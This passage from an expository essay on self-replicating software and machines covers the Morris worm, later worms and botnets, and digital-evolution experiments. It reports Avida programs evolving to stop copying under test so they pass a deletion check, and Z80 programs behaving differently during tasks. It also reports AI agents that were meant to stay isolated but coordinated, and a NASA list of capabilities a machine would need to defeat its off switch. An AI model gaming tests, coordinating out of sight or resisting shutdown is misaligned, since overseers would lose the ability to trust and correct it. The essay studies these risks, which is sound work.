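However, one copy in seven skipped the check and stayed. Eichin and Rochlis, Seeley, and Spafford all give this figure in their analyses of the code. The Second Circuit describes the rule a little differently, saying that the worm copied itself every seventh time a computer answered "yes", meaning that it already had a copy. In the code, the new copy was already running when a random draw determined whether it would make the check. According to the court, Morris added the rule because administrators might otherwise protect their machines by programming them to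 answer "yes" falsely.

The exception defeated the check, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 70 new copies arrive at an infected computer every hour. If one in seven stays, the computer gains 10 permanent copies an hour, or 240 a day.

Morris expected restarts to clear the copies away, because shutting down a computer killed the worm. The court says that computers were typically shut down every week or two. Even if the computer in the illustration were restarted weekly, it would accumulate 1,680 copies before the first restart. To accumulate only ten, it could receive no more than 70 arrivals a week, or one every 2.4 hours. The rule might have worked at that rate, but the court noted that Morris had underestimated how often the worm would try to reinfect a machine. Letting fewer copies skip the check would not have solved the problem either. If only one copy in 70 skipped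 it, the computer would still gain a copy every hour and have 168 by the end of the week.

The real rate of arrivals varied by site. Spafford mentions a machine at the University of Chicago that logged over 225 infection attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours, or about 30 an hour. If every attempt had succeeded, the machine would have gained about four permanent copies an hour. But the log covers only one method of attack from one university, so it doesn't show how many copies a badly affected machine received.

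The illustration also treats the rate of arrivals as fixed, but it rose with the number of copies. According to Eichin and Rochlis, a machine with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to their number. Suppose each permanent copy puts *a* new copies on other machines before a restart removes it. One in seven of the new copies is permanent, so each permanent copy leaves an average of *a*/7 permanent successors, which is its reproduction number. If *a* is above seven, the number of permanent copies keeps growing, even when every vulnerable machine already has the worm. The one-in-seven rule therefore slowed the growth but set no upper limit on the number of copies.

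Seven arrivals in a week is not many for a program that resumed its attacks every few minutes. Each copy kept a list of machines it had infected, but Seeley found that it cleared those entries every 12 hours. A new copy also started without its parent's list, so it would try to infect its parent's machine.

Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, but there were others, and one could have acted faster. A copy that lost the random draw kept guessing passwords and attacking other machines until it reached a certain point in its work, and only then quit. In the illustration, 60 of the 70 hourly arrivals make the check, and each check eventually removes one copy. If the losing copy takes half an hour to exit, about 30 surplus copies are running at any moment, even if the check never fails. The permanent copies would need three hours to reach that number.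 The Utah machine became unusable in 77 minutes, which suggests that accumulation at ten copies an hour was not the only cause there.

The check could also fail. Eichin and Rochlis found that if several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other, each might look for an existing copy before any had begun to listen. All of them would then try to become the listener, but only one would succeed. The others would keep running, exempt from all later checks.

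The two copies had only a few seconds for parts of their exchange. On a busy, slow machine they could run out of time, and the new copy then stayed. Each infection also slowed the machine further by running a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. More copies therefore made the check more likely to fail, and each failure added another copy.

The court cited estimates that dealing with the worm cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. It upheld Morris's conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorization, but not that he intended the resulting loss.

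### A greeting card and a repair program

A year before the Morris worm, a German student wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen of an IBM terminal. Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999) explains that it also sent itself to everyone on the user's list of e-mail contacts, including any mailing lists. It was not strictly a worm, because the recipient had to run it. In December 1987, the program overwhelmed IBM's network and other large mainframe networks. Ducklin (2022) points out in *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm* that it did not scramble or delete files, and that the bandwidth it used caused the disruption.

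Sending a greeting to 50 people is ordinary. But if each of them runs the program and has 50 contacts, the second round produces 2,500 messages and the third 125,000. In practice, many people would share contacts, so the program would reach fewer different people. This would not reduce the traffic in the same way, because the network has to carry each message even if the recipient has already had one.

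The Welchia worm of August 2003 might have helped individual computer owners, but it left the network as a whole worse off. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that another worm, Blaster, was already exploiting. Its payload then removed Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's fix for the flaw, and restarted the machine. To find more computers, each copy sent out "pings", short messages that a computer normally answers if it is switched on. One ping adds very little traffic, but so many copies were sending them that they overloaded networks. Each repaired computer went on to search for others, so every successful repair added to the traffic.

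### Were these only programming mistakes?

Careless programming partly explains these cases. The Morris worm had a badly designed check, the PARC worm had a limit that counted the wrong thing, and better programmers might have avoided both errors. A careful reader of Morris's code could have noticed that losing copies were slow to quit, and might have questioned the one-in-seven rule. But it is unclear which of these faults would have shown up in a test of one copy on one computer.

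| Fault | What a test would need to show it |
|---|---|
| PARC worm keeps recruiting when new segments crash | A working segment and a copy that always crashes |
| PARC worm duplicates itself when the network splits | Two segments and a broken connection |
| PARC machines overload the restart server | Up to 120 machines restarting together |
| One in seven Morris copies ignores the others | Repeated infections at a realistic rate |
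| Morris copies that arrive together escape the check | Two copies starting within seconds of each other |
| Morris check fails on a busy machine | Two copies and a heavy load |
| Losing Morris copies are slow to quit | Two copies |
| Christmas Tree floods the mail system | Many users with contact lists |
| Welchia floods networks with pings | Many infected machines on one network |

The serious faults in the Morris worm required at least two copies of it, and some required many. A single copy did contain a visible mistake, but it was easy to find and did no harm. About one time in 15, the worm was supposed to send a byte to a computer at Berkeley, but the code used the wrong kind of connection and nothing was sent. Eichin and Rochlis observe that the program would have received an error message on every attempt if Morris had checked for one.

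"Mistake" is also a slightly misleading word for Christmas Tree and Welchia. Their copies did roughly what their authors had written them to do, but the authors misjudged what many copies would do together. Morris made the same kind of error when he chose one in seven. Whether that ratio was safe depended on how often copies arrived, which was determined by the network and the other copies, so he could not have worked it out from his own program alone.

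The later PARC worms are good evidence that people can find and fix such faults. But Shoch and Hupp had favourable conditions, including nearly identical machines, cooperative users, a log of what each segment did and a way to stop everything. They also learned by running whole populations, which is hard to do safely with a program meant for the open Internet. Seeley and his colleagues were interested in simulating the Morris worm's population controls. A simulation would avoid that danger, but it would still need a realistic rate of infection.

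A test population also has to be large enough. Testing two Altos would reveal the problem with split networks but not the overloaded server. The test should also allow for unplanned contact between the units. OpenAI had intended about 1,200 AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) to work in isolation, but they communicated and many acted together, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

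## How copies come to differ from the original design

Even a well-designed population test covers only the original program. If copies can differ from their parents and pass on the differences, later generations may run a program that nobody wrote or tested. Some differences change how fast a copy multiplies, and the faster types make up a growing share of the population.

This is natural selection, which needs copies, heritable differences between them, and unequal rates of copying. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who lists the requirements as replication, variation and differential fitness. None of the three requires intelligence or intent. A program's share rises if it leaves more copies than the others do, even if it doesn't want descendants or represent anything at all.

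### How many copies contain errors

Suppose a copier gets each bit of a description wrong with probability *u*, and the errors are independent. A description of *L* bits then comes out perfect with probability

(1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small

If a design is a million bits long and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being miscopied, the chance of an exact copy is 0.999, so about one copy in a thousand is altered. A population that starts from one unit and doubles ten times has made 1,023 copies, probably including an altered one. After 20 doublings, about a thousand copyings will have introduced an error.

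The next table applies the formula to replicators described earlier. The error rates are assumptions chosen for comparison.

| Replicator | Description length | Errors per bit | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | 3,008 bits | 1 in a billion | 1 in 330,000 |
| Von Neumann's grid machine | About a million bits | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lunar factory (upper estimate) | About a trillion bits | 1 in a billion | All, with about 1,000 errors each |
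| Lunar factory (upper estimate) | About a trillion bits | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 1,000 |

If a machine's description is a million times longer, it must be copied a million times more accurately to keep the same share of perfect copies. Engineers can reach very low error rates by having each machine check its description before using it, so they can partly choose how accurate the copying is.

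Errors can also occur when a machine builds the body of its copy. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's "minimal assembler", a molecular machine of about 20 million atoms that could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At that rate, if each atom takes one operation, about 18% of the machines would contain a fault. At the rate Drexler expected of mature designs, one error in a million billion operations, about one machine in 50 million would. These faults are in the body, not the description, so the offspring don't inherit them directly.

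### How a faster variant takes over

Most errors in a description either make no difference or stop the copy from working, but occasionally one makes copying faster. Suppose a variant's doubling time is 10% shorter than the original's. The variant doubles 100 times while the original doubles 90 times, so its numbers relative to the original increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A variant that began as one unit in a million would make up half the population after the original had doubled about 180 times.

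No physical population could grow for that long. A single 100-ton lunar factory that doubled 90 times would produce a mass some 20 million times that of the Earth. But selection can happen without growth. If wear removes originals and variants at the same rate and new units replace the losses, the total can stay constant while the variant gains on the original at the same pace.

This is why selection has little effect during a short outbreak. Slammer infected about 75,000 computers in about 16 doublings, during which a variant with a 10% advantage, present from the start, would have gained a factor of only three and a half. A population that survives for years is much more likely to change.

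### What the NASA team expected of reproducing factories

The 1980 NASA study (Freitas and Gilbreath) includes a passage headed "Sociobiology of machines". Sociobiology explains social behaviour by natural selection, and the team suggests that such explanations may suit machines better than animals. Critics of sociobiology ask where in the genes selfishness or distrust of strangers is supposed to reside. The question is easy to answer for a machine, because its behaviour comes from its program, and a factory that reproduces passes that program to its offspring.

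The team's simplest example is a machine that copies itself and does nothing else. In the growth plan where each factory builds three replicas and then turns to useful production, an error could delete the instruction to start production, and the factory may then go on building replicas. If it builds six in the time a normal factory takes to build three and do its share of production, the altered line grows much faster. After five generations, the newest generation has 243 factories in the normal line and 7,776 in the altered line, but the altered factories make no oxygen or solar cells.

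A rule of favouring relatives could spread in the same way. The team thought it sensible for machines to repair and supply others built like themselves, and to dismantle any that differed greatly, including badly damaged units of their own line. Even if nobody programmed this rule, one reproducing machine might acquire it by chance. Its copies would help one another and dismantle their competitors, and after some generations every machine would have the rule. At first this might help the makers, because the originals would dismantle machines that had changed too much. But once a variant became common, it could dismantle the originals and any corrected model that people sent to replace it.

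The team expected machines to come to rely on signals of kinship rather than close inspection, which is risky if the inspector may be hostile. An unrelated machine that gave the signal would receive repairs, materials and energy from other machines, and could use what it saved to make more copies. Machines that happened to detect false signals would then do better than others. The team added that unrelated machines might also come to exchange help if they lived long, stayed in contact and depended on one another, which would create further opportunities for cheating.

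The team inferred all of this from biological theory, mainly the work of Hamilton and Trivers, and had no population of machines to test it on.

### Parasites in Tierra

About a decade later, Ray started a population of programs from a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he put this "ancestor" into Tierra, his virtual computer, which had room for 60,000 instructions. Ray gave the ancestor only the ability to copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy.

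The programs took turns running on the processor, each for a short time. A program could read and run its neighbours' code, but could write only in its own memory. When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that had caused the most errors. Ray also made the copying unreliable by having one bit flip for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3% to 8% of the ancestor's copies contained an error. Other bits flipped at random, and instructions occasionally gave slightly wrong results.

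Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed. One arose from a single flipped bit. Tierran programs locate code by searching for marker patterns. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. The error changed 1100 to 1110, so the altered program stopped measuring itself when it reached the copying routine. It calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produced a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine.

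The offspring could not reproduce alone. But when it searched for the pattern 1100, it found the copying routine in a neighbouring program and ran it there to copy itself. It had fewer instructions to copy than its host, so it competed well for space. Such a program would have appeared sterile if tested by itself, because it would have had no neighbours to supply the missing routine.

Programs resistant to the parasites then appeared. When Ray placed one parasite between two resistant 79-instruction programs, it multiplied briefly and died out, whereas it could coexist with the original ancestor indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the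 parasites to extinction. This left communities of closely related programs, some of which could reproduce only in groups, and cheating programs later invaded these groups. The NASA team's guesses about cooperation among relatives and its exploitation were reasonable, at least for programs of this kind.

Copying also became faster. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Ray reports a gain of 5.75 times within a few hours in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Some programs had come to do more work on each pass through a repeated piece of code, a technique human programmers call unrolling the loop.

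The rule for sharing processor time strongly influenced which programs spread. If every program got an equal slice, short programs had an advantage because they needed fewer steps per copy. Ray could remove this advantage by making slices proportional to length, or reverse it by giving long programs even more. The ancestor's code would be the same in each case, so no one could tell from reading it how its descendants would change.

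### Programs that stopped copying during tests

Avida is another virtual world of self-copying programs. Programs that perform tasks get extra processor time, so they copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, a researcher who worked with Avida, tried to stop the programs from getting faster so that he could study how they cope with high mutation rates without improvements in speed affecting the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

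Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement and they passed. In the normal environment, where the inputs varied, these programs copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because programs now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the population itself and deleting any program that would have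 copied faster than its ancestors.

These programs could pass the test without representing it or the experimenter, so their behaviour need not have been deception. The test removed only the fast copiers it could detect, and the undetected ones reproduced. Used this way over many generations, a test breeds programs that pass it. Ofria's last method avoided the problem by measuring copying where it mattered, instead of predicting it from a trial under special conditions.

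### Replicators that arise from random code

Ray began with a replicator he had written, while more recent experiments begin with random bytes. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let short random programs run together and overwrite one another, and self-copying programs emerged. On a two-dimensional grid, one of these programs quickly filled the space, and its descendants later diverged into different types.

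In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) studied how replicators appear separately from how they spread. BFF is a very simple programming language whose 64-byte programs can rewrite themselves. Random sampling took about 29 million tries to find a replicator. Letting programs interact reduced this to about five million, but random sampling with a better mix of bytes needed only 94,000. Chance alone is therefore enough to produce a replicator in this language. Interaction was needed for a takeover, since a replicator can't spread unless its code can run on other programs' memory. When the team blocked certain kinds of copying between programs, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

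Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested the NASA team's worry about neglected work most directly, in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They filled a simulated world with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, in the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The programs were divided into 32 groups, each with a polynomial to calculate. In every round, a program that gave correct answers for three inputs was up to about three times as likely as the others to interact with a partner. An interaction joined the two programs and ran them as one. The experimenters never copied any programs, so a program reproduced only if its own code overwrote its partner.

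The first replicators to dominate used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that solved polynomials, so the population could solve fewer of them. A more compact type later took over, using a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes and left room for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems recovered and grew. The compact type was also less likely to stop working when an error occurred, and it took over even when the experimenters removed the advantage for correct answers, though more slowly.

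Replicators can come to neglect useful work, depending on whether the work helps or hinders copying. The experimenters rewarded useful work, and once a replicator had room for both working and copying, programs that did both outcompeted the others. The NASA factories had no such reward, and production used up time and materials that could have gone into replicas.

Rewards can also have side effects. When Cicala and colleagues penalised programs for using many steps during the task, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, they stopped early only during the task. The processor stored the task's input number, which was non-zero in 15 cases out of 16, in a place that always held zero during interactions. Programs that branched on this value could save steps in the task and still run their copying code afterwards. As in Avida, this required only an unplanned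 difference between the task and normal running.

In a comparison run, the experimenters did the copying, so the programs carried no copying code. These programs solved more of the harder problems than the ones that copied themselves. Letting programs control their own reproduction therefore made them less useful, even in an experiment where nothing could escape.

### Why altered machines usually break

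Drexler, who had raised the alarm about grey goo, also made the best-known argument that engineered replicators would not evolve. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* gives his own summary. A system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates, and sometimes benefits from, significant changes that happen one at a time and without coordination. After each change, it must still work well enough to compete. Organisms meet this condition to a useful degree because their tissues grow around one another, so a slightly longer bone gets slightly longer muscles. In a machine made of rigid, closely fitting parts, a slightly larger gear jams against the next one unless that gear changes too.

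An improvement that needs two changes at once is far less likely to arise than one that needs a single change. If a particular change to the description happens once in a billion copies, it will occur about a thousand times among a trillion copies. An improvement that needs two such changes in the same copy, because either alone is fatal, happens once in a billion billion copies. Among a trillion copies, the chance of it occurring even once is about one in a million.

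Freitas and Merkle conclude that it should be possible to build machines that replicate but can't evolve, by giving up the general abilities von Neumann wanted. They want small changes in a design to reliably produce a machine that doesn't work. Ray thought that ordinary machine code was "brittle", meaning that almost any random change ruins a program, and that computer worms and viruses could replicate but not evolve. This is partly why he designed a special language for Tierra. Even so, he kept Tierra's programs inside a virtual computer, in case code evolving on a real one produced viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

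The Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* argues that evolution acts on a machine's description, not its body, so a rigid machine can still evolve if small changes to its description tend to produce other workable machines. If the description specifies every gear separately, enlarging one will jam the mechanism. But if it gives a single scale from which the constructor calculates all the gears, changing that number produces a complete set that still fits. The two descriptions could produce identical machines, even though the line built from the single scale is much more likely to evolve.

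Calcott (2014) objects that the debate has relied too much on simple mechanical examples. Software engineers constantly make incremental changes to large, complex systems, and they organise programs to allow this. Some engineered systems are therefore more like organisms than a gearbox is. This undermines the idea that anything designed must be brittle, though it doesn't show that random changes would work, since programmers choose and test their changes.

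The Z80 experiment is also evidence against the claim that code is always too brittle to evolve, because its programs evolved in the instruction set of a real processor. However, errors did unusually little harm in this experiment. Each pair of programs had only 64 bytes of memory, and any address past the end wrapped around to the beginning, so a stray instruction could not damage anything else. A program stuck in a loop stopped when it ran out of steps. On an ordinary computer, the operating system would have shut down many of these programs.

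Brittle code can still do harm. Shoch and Hupp suspected that corrupted copies of their program, which crashed at once without reproducing, had disabled dozens of machines at Xerox PARC.

### Too many errors

A high error rate can also end a lineage, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Suppose each unit makes *R* copies before something removes it, and a share *Q* of the copies work. The population can sustain itself only if *R* × *Q* is at least 1. If every error is fatal, *Q* is e^(−*uL*), and the condition becomes

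*uL* ≤ ln *R*

A unit that makes two copies can tolerate an average of 0.69 errors per copy, and one that makes a thousand can tolerate 6.9. Making 500 times as many copies therefore raises the tolerance only tenfold. Lunar factories with a thousand errors in every description would die out quickly unless nearly all the errors were harmless.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, discusses a form of error catastrophe that leaves the machine's description intact. Inaccurate machines make slightly inaccurate parts, and machines built from those parts are less accurate still. This qualifies the earlier rule that a parent with a bent arm has offspring with straight ones, which holds if the bent arm can still build accurately. If it can't, the damage may pass to later generations even though the description hasn't changed.

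Kowald applied this to self-replicating space probes to explain why none has turned up in the solar system. In his simple model, a probe's quality after *n* generations is *S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ, and the years it needs to copy itself are

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*d)

Here *S*d is the quality below which copying fails, and *k* sets the speed of copying. Kowald chose *q* = 0.95, so each generation's quality is 5% lower than the last, with *S*d = 0.1 and *k* = 425. A first-generation copy takes 500 years, a thirtieth-generation copy takes about 3,700 years, and copying stops after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light years from home.

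The model always ends in breakdown because it assumes a loss in every generation. Kowald acknowledges that breakdown is not inevitable. In models of living cells, errors accumulate until the cell fails if accuracy is below a certain threshold, but settle at a stable level if it is above. Real cells normally stay above the threshold, and a probe could too. He argues that engineers would not make probes that accurate, because greater accuracy takes more time and equipment, and nobody alive at the launch would benefit from probes that arrive tens of thousands of years later.

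That may be true of many builders, but it explains the empty solar system only if it is true of all of them. The model also treats every probe in a generation as equally worn. If some copies turned out better than others, they would reproduce sooner and leave more offspring, and selection would counteract the decline.

This kind of decay would come far too late to serve as a safeguard. If every machine in Kowald's model built two copies, the twentieth generation would contain about a million machines, at 36% of the original quality and still able to reproduce. The forty-fifth generation, the first unable to reproduce, would contain 35 trillion.

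### When copies drift away from the design

The two sides of this argument are mostly right, but about different replicators. Drexler's case is strong for a machine whose parts fit closely, whose description is copied accurately and specifies each part separately, and whose population operates only briefly. Errors would be rare and usually fatal, and a small advantage would have little time to spread. Slammer also fits this description fairly well.

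Selection becomes a practical concern when errors get through, many altered copies still work, and the population keeps replacing its members for a long time. Ray designed Tierra to meet all three conditions, but a designer could also meet them unintentionally. Freitas and Merkle point out that evolutionary algorithms, which improve a design by small random steps, move through a series of workable variations. Slightly altered versions of a replicator designed this way are therefore more likely to work than slightly altered versions of one that an engineer designed as a whole.

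Drexler's argument and the formula for copying fidelity both concern changes made blindly, but a machine might instead revise its own description. Freitas and Gilbreath observe that an animal's brain can't rewrite its DNA, while a replicating factory's computer could access and update its construction program. Copies of an AI model could likewise differ because of notes that earlier copies left them. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann showed how machines could have offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents. Perfect copying would not prevent revisions to the description, because the copier would reproduce the revised version exactly. Brittleness would also offer less protection, since a single revision could enlarge both gears at once.

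## Why a spreading population is hard to switch off

Someone can stop a single machine by switching it off once, but to stop a spreading population, people have to deal with every copy that can still reproduce, including the ones they haven't found, faster than new copies appear. Infected computers can also reinfect ones that people have already cleaned.

A stop signal would be much easier, as it was at Xerox PARC, but it has to reach every copy. Each copy of WannaCry, a worm that caused disruption around the world in 2017, tried to contact a particular internet domain and stopped spreading if it got an answer. A researcher registered the domain, which slowed the worm on networks connected to the internet. But *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026), a guide to removing old worms from industrial networks, reports that WannaCry is still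 spreading inside networks with no outside connection, where no copy gets an answer.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before something removes it. The population grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A program that makes one new copy a day and survives for four days has an *R* of 4. People can lower *R* by removing copies sooner or by leaving them fewer places to spread.

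Suppose people protect a share *p* of the possible hosts, and copies choose their targets at random. The same share of attempts then fails, so each copy leaves only *R*(1 − *p*) successors. The population declines if

*R*(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*R*

If *R* is 4, people must protect more than 75% of the hosts. The threshold is 50% for an *R* of 2 and 99% for an *R* of 100.

In the extreme case of the Slammer worm, each copy at first found a new victim about every 14 seconds. If operators had needed an hour to remove a copy, *R*, the number of machines each copy infects before it is removed, would have been about 257. Stopping the spread would then have required fixing 99.6% of vulnerable machines beforehand. Removing each copy within ten seconds would have lowered *R* to about 0.7, and the worm would have died out without any fix.

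The formula assumes that protection always works and that unprotected hosts are scattered evenly. If unprotected hosts are concentrated in one factory's network, a worm can persist there even when overall protection is well past the threshold.

### What survivors do after a purge

Destroying copies without protecting their hosts does not change *R*. If people destroy 99.9% of a freely growing population, it returns to its old size after ten doublings. That would take ten years for lunar factories that double every year, but 85 seconds for a worm spreading at Slammer's early rate. Destroying 99.9999% would delay the recovery by only another ten doublings. People would have to destroy half of such a population in every doubling time just to keep it from growing.

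The copies that survive a shutdown attempt have a substantial chance of dying out by luck only if there are very few of them. In a simple model where copies reproduce and disappear at constant rates, one survivor's line dies out by chance with probability 1/*R*. If *R* is 4, that probability is one in four, but the probability that the lines of ten survivors all die out is about one in a million.

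A purge is much more useful if people use the time it gains to protect the hosts. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, wrote a tool that removed the Conficker worm from a computer's memory. Organisations reported that cleaned computers caught the worm again after a restart, so the group also wrote a "vaccination" tool to keep it out.

### The unpluggability problem

Freitas and Gilbreath discuss the common reassurance that people can always pull the plug, whatever goes wrong. Their NASA team asked whether a designer could give a replicator a mechanism that lets outsiders interrupt it, and that it could not get round by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. The team also asked what the least sophisticated machine would be that could discover and defeat such a mechanism. It reached no firm answer, but thought the machine would need at least four capabilities:

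- forming new concepts, which it would need to arrive at the idea of an off switch
- inspecting itself, to find the switch
- writing its own programs
- rebuilding or re-equipping itself, especially if the switch is a piece of hardware

A machine that lacked any one of these probably couldn't stop people from turning it off. The team did not know whether all four together would be enough.

A self-replicating factory would already have some of this ability, because repairing machines involves inspecting and rebuilding them. The team also doubted that a designer could protect the switch by leaving it out of the machine's description. Laing, a computer scientist, had shown that a machine could reproduce by examining its own body, without a stored description.

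However, a population can be hard to stop even if its units have none of the four capabilities. Suppose every unit has a switch that always works, and a technician needs a day to find a unit and turn it off. A population of 1,000 that doubles every week starts by adding about 100 units a day. Fifty technicians could turn off only 50 a day, so they would fall behind on the first day.

The NASA team also argued that a switch can work and still be too harmful to use. It asked whether society could unplug all its computers, or the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. It thought that undoing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people.

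Industrial networks are a smaller-scale example. In *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart writes that companies installing their first network monitoring in years often find between 10 and 70 different worms. The infected computers run essential equipment, many are too old for modern security software, and taking them out of service would be dangerous and expensive. Carhart and Hoff warn that a badly planned clean-up can do more harm than the worm, and they consider it legitimate to leave a worm in place if the owner understands the risk and keeps watch. Owners could get rid of a worm that nobody needs by scrapping the infected machines, but they have lost control of it because they need those machines.

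### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a few weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the response to the worm, written for the US government, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. If the other 70% were safe and the number of infections was still growing, then *R* was above 3.3 by the threshold formula. This is only a rough guide, because a version released in late December could also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, which the fix did not prevent.

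The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that take instructions from an operator. Every day, each copy of the worm used a formula to generate 250 domain names and checked those domains for instructions. Security companies, researchers and internet registries formed a working group that took over or blocked the domains before the worm's author could use them. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day. The group blocked most of these too, with help from registries in more than 100 countries.

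Members of the Conficker Working Group told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Some thought a complete clean-up had never been realistic. The group blocked the domains through which the author could send the worm instructions, but its copies could keep spreading without any.

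The domains also gave researchers a record of which machines were still contacting them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these logs to follow the worm in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. In a typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the fix came out. By then the worm had apparently reached nearly every machine it could, and new infections only balanced clean-ups. The number of infected machines then fell by a median of 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

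Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to notify the owners of infected computers, usually through their internet providers, and help them remove the infection. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in countries with these centres. They suggest that some providers may have ignored Conficker because its author could no longer use it. This would have been a mistake, because a computer vulnerable to one worm is often vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker logs. The overlap was 6% when the team compared the lists day by day.

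Estimates of how many machines Conficker has infected are hard to compare. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017) puts the original outbreak at up to 15 million machines. In 2011, SecurityWeek put the number of computers with the first two versions at about two million. CyberScoop also reports that the security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections during 2017, but a yearly count can include the same machine several times.

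There is no worldwide count of Conficker infections for 2026. If the decline of 37% a year had continued from a million machines in 2014, fewer than 4,000 would still be infected. Carhart and Hoff nevertheless describe Conficker as one of the most common malicious programs in industrial networks. Both can be true because machines that cannot reach the internet never appeared in the logs. Removal is also hardest in industrial networks, where a single contractor's USB stick or one missed spare computer can bring the worm back and force the cleaners to start again.

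### Mirai and other botnets of household devices

Mirai infected cheap internet-connected devices such as routers and video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, puts its peak at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Its operators used them to flood targets with up to 1.1 terabits of traffic per second. Catching the original operators could not end it, because one of its creators published the code in 2016 and other people have built variants from it ever since. The variants compete for a limited supply of vulnerable devices.

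The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) says that four botnets more recent than Mirai, called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, had infected more than three million devices by March 2026, at least ten times Mirai's peak. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the online infrastructure behind them that month. This stops the operators from controlling the devices, but it doesn't fix the weaknesses that let the programs in.

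Mohammed and colleagues studied what happened to the Mozi botnet after it lost its operators. Mozi has spread among household devices since 2019, and every infected device stores the program and passes it on directly. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced Mozi with a harmless program. In 2025 the researchers still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, about as many as earlier studies had found in 2019 and 2022, although many people had considered the botnet dead. They saw no new versions or instructions, and the most recent flaw that Mozi exploited dated from 2022.

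Half of the infections ended within about ten hours, yet the daily total hardly changed, so new infections were replacing old ones as fast as they ended. On average, each infection caused about one more, meaning that *R* was close to 1. Cleaning any one device, or waiting for its owner to restart it, therefore made almost no difference to the total.

New hosts also kept arriving. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. The researchers suspect that old or discontinued devices had come online there. Even after people have protected enough hosts to stop its spread, a population can recover because each new unprotected host lowers the protected share.

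The botnet Sality lasted even longer. It had infected Windows computers since 2003, and its copies passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize. CircleID cites a Europol estimate of up to a million infected machines at its peak. On 31 August 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike, working with police in several countries, used this design to disrupt the botnet. CyberScoop explains that they manipulated the lists that copies used to find each other, so the operator could no longer see the infected machines. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) says that the operator had been able to reach more than 15,000 machines.

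Those machines were still infected, and internet providers were helping to trace their owners. Sality also hides inside ordinary program files. According to Carhart and Hoff, one infected file on a shared drive can reinfect every computer that opens it, even without an operator.

### Predator machines

If people can't reach every unit, they could build machines to do it. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest predator machines that attack one kind of replicator, or that take apart any foreign machine they meet and store the pieces. They claim that adding the same number of predators every year can control an exponentially growing population if destroying a machine is far quicker than replicating one.

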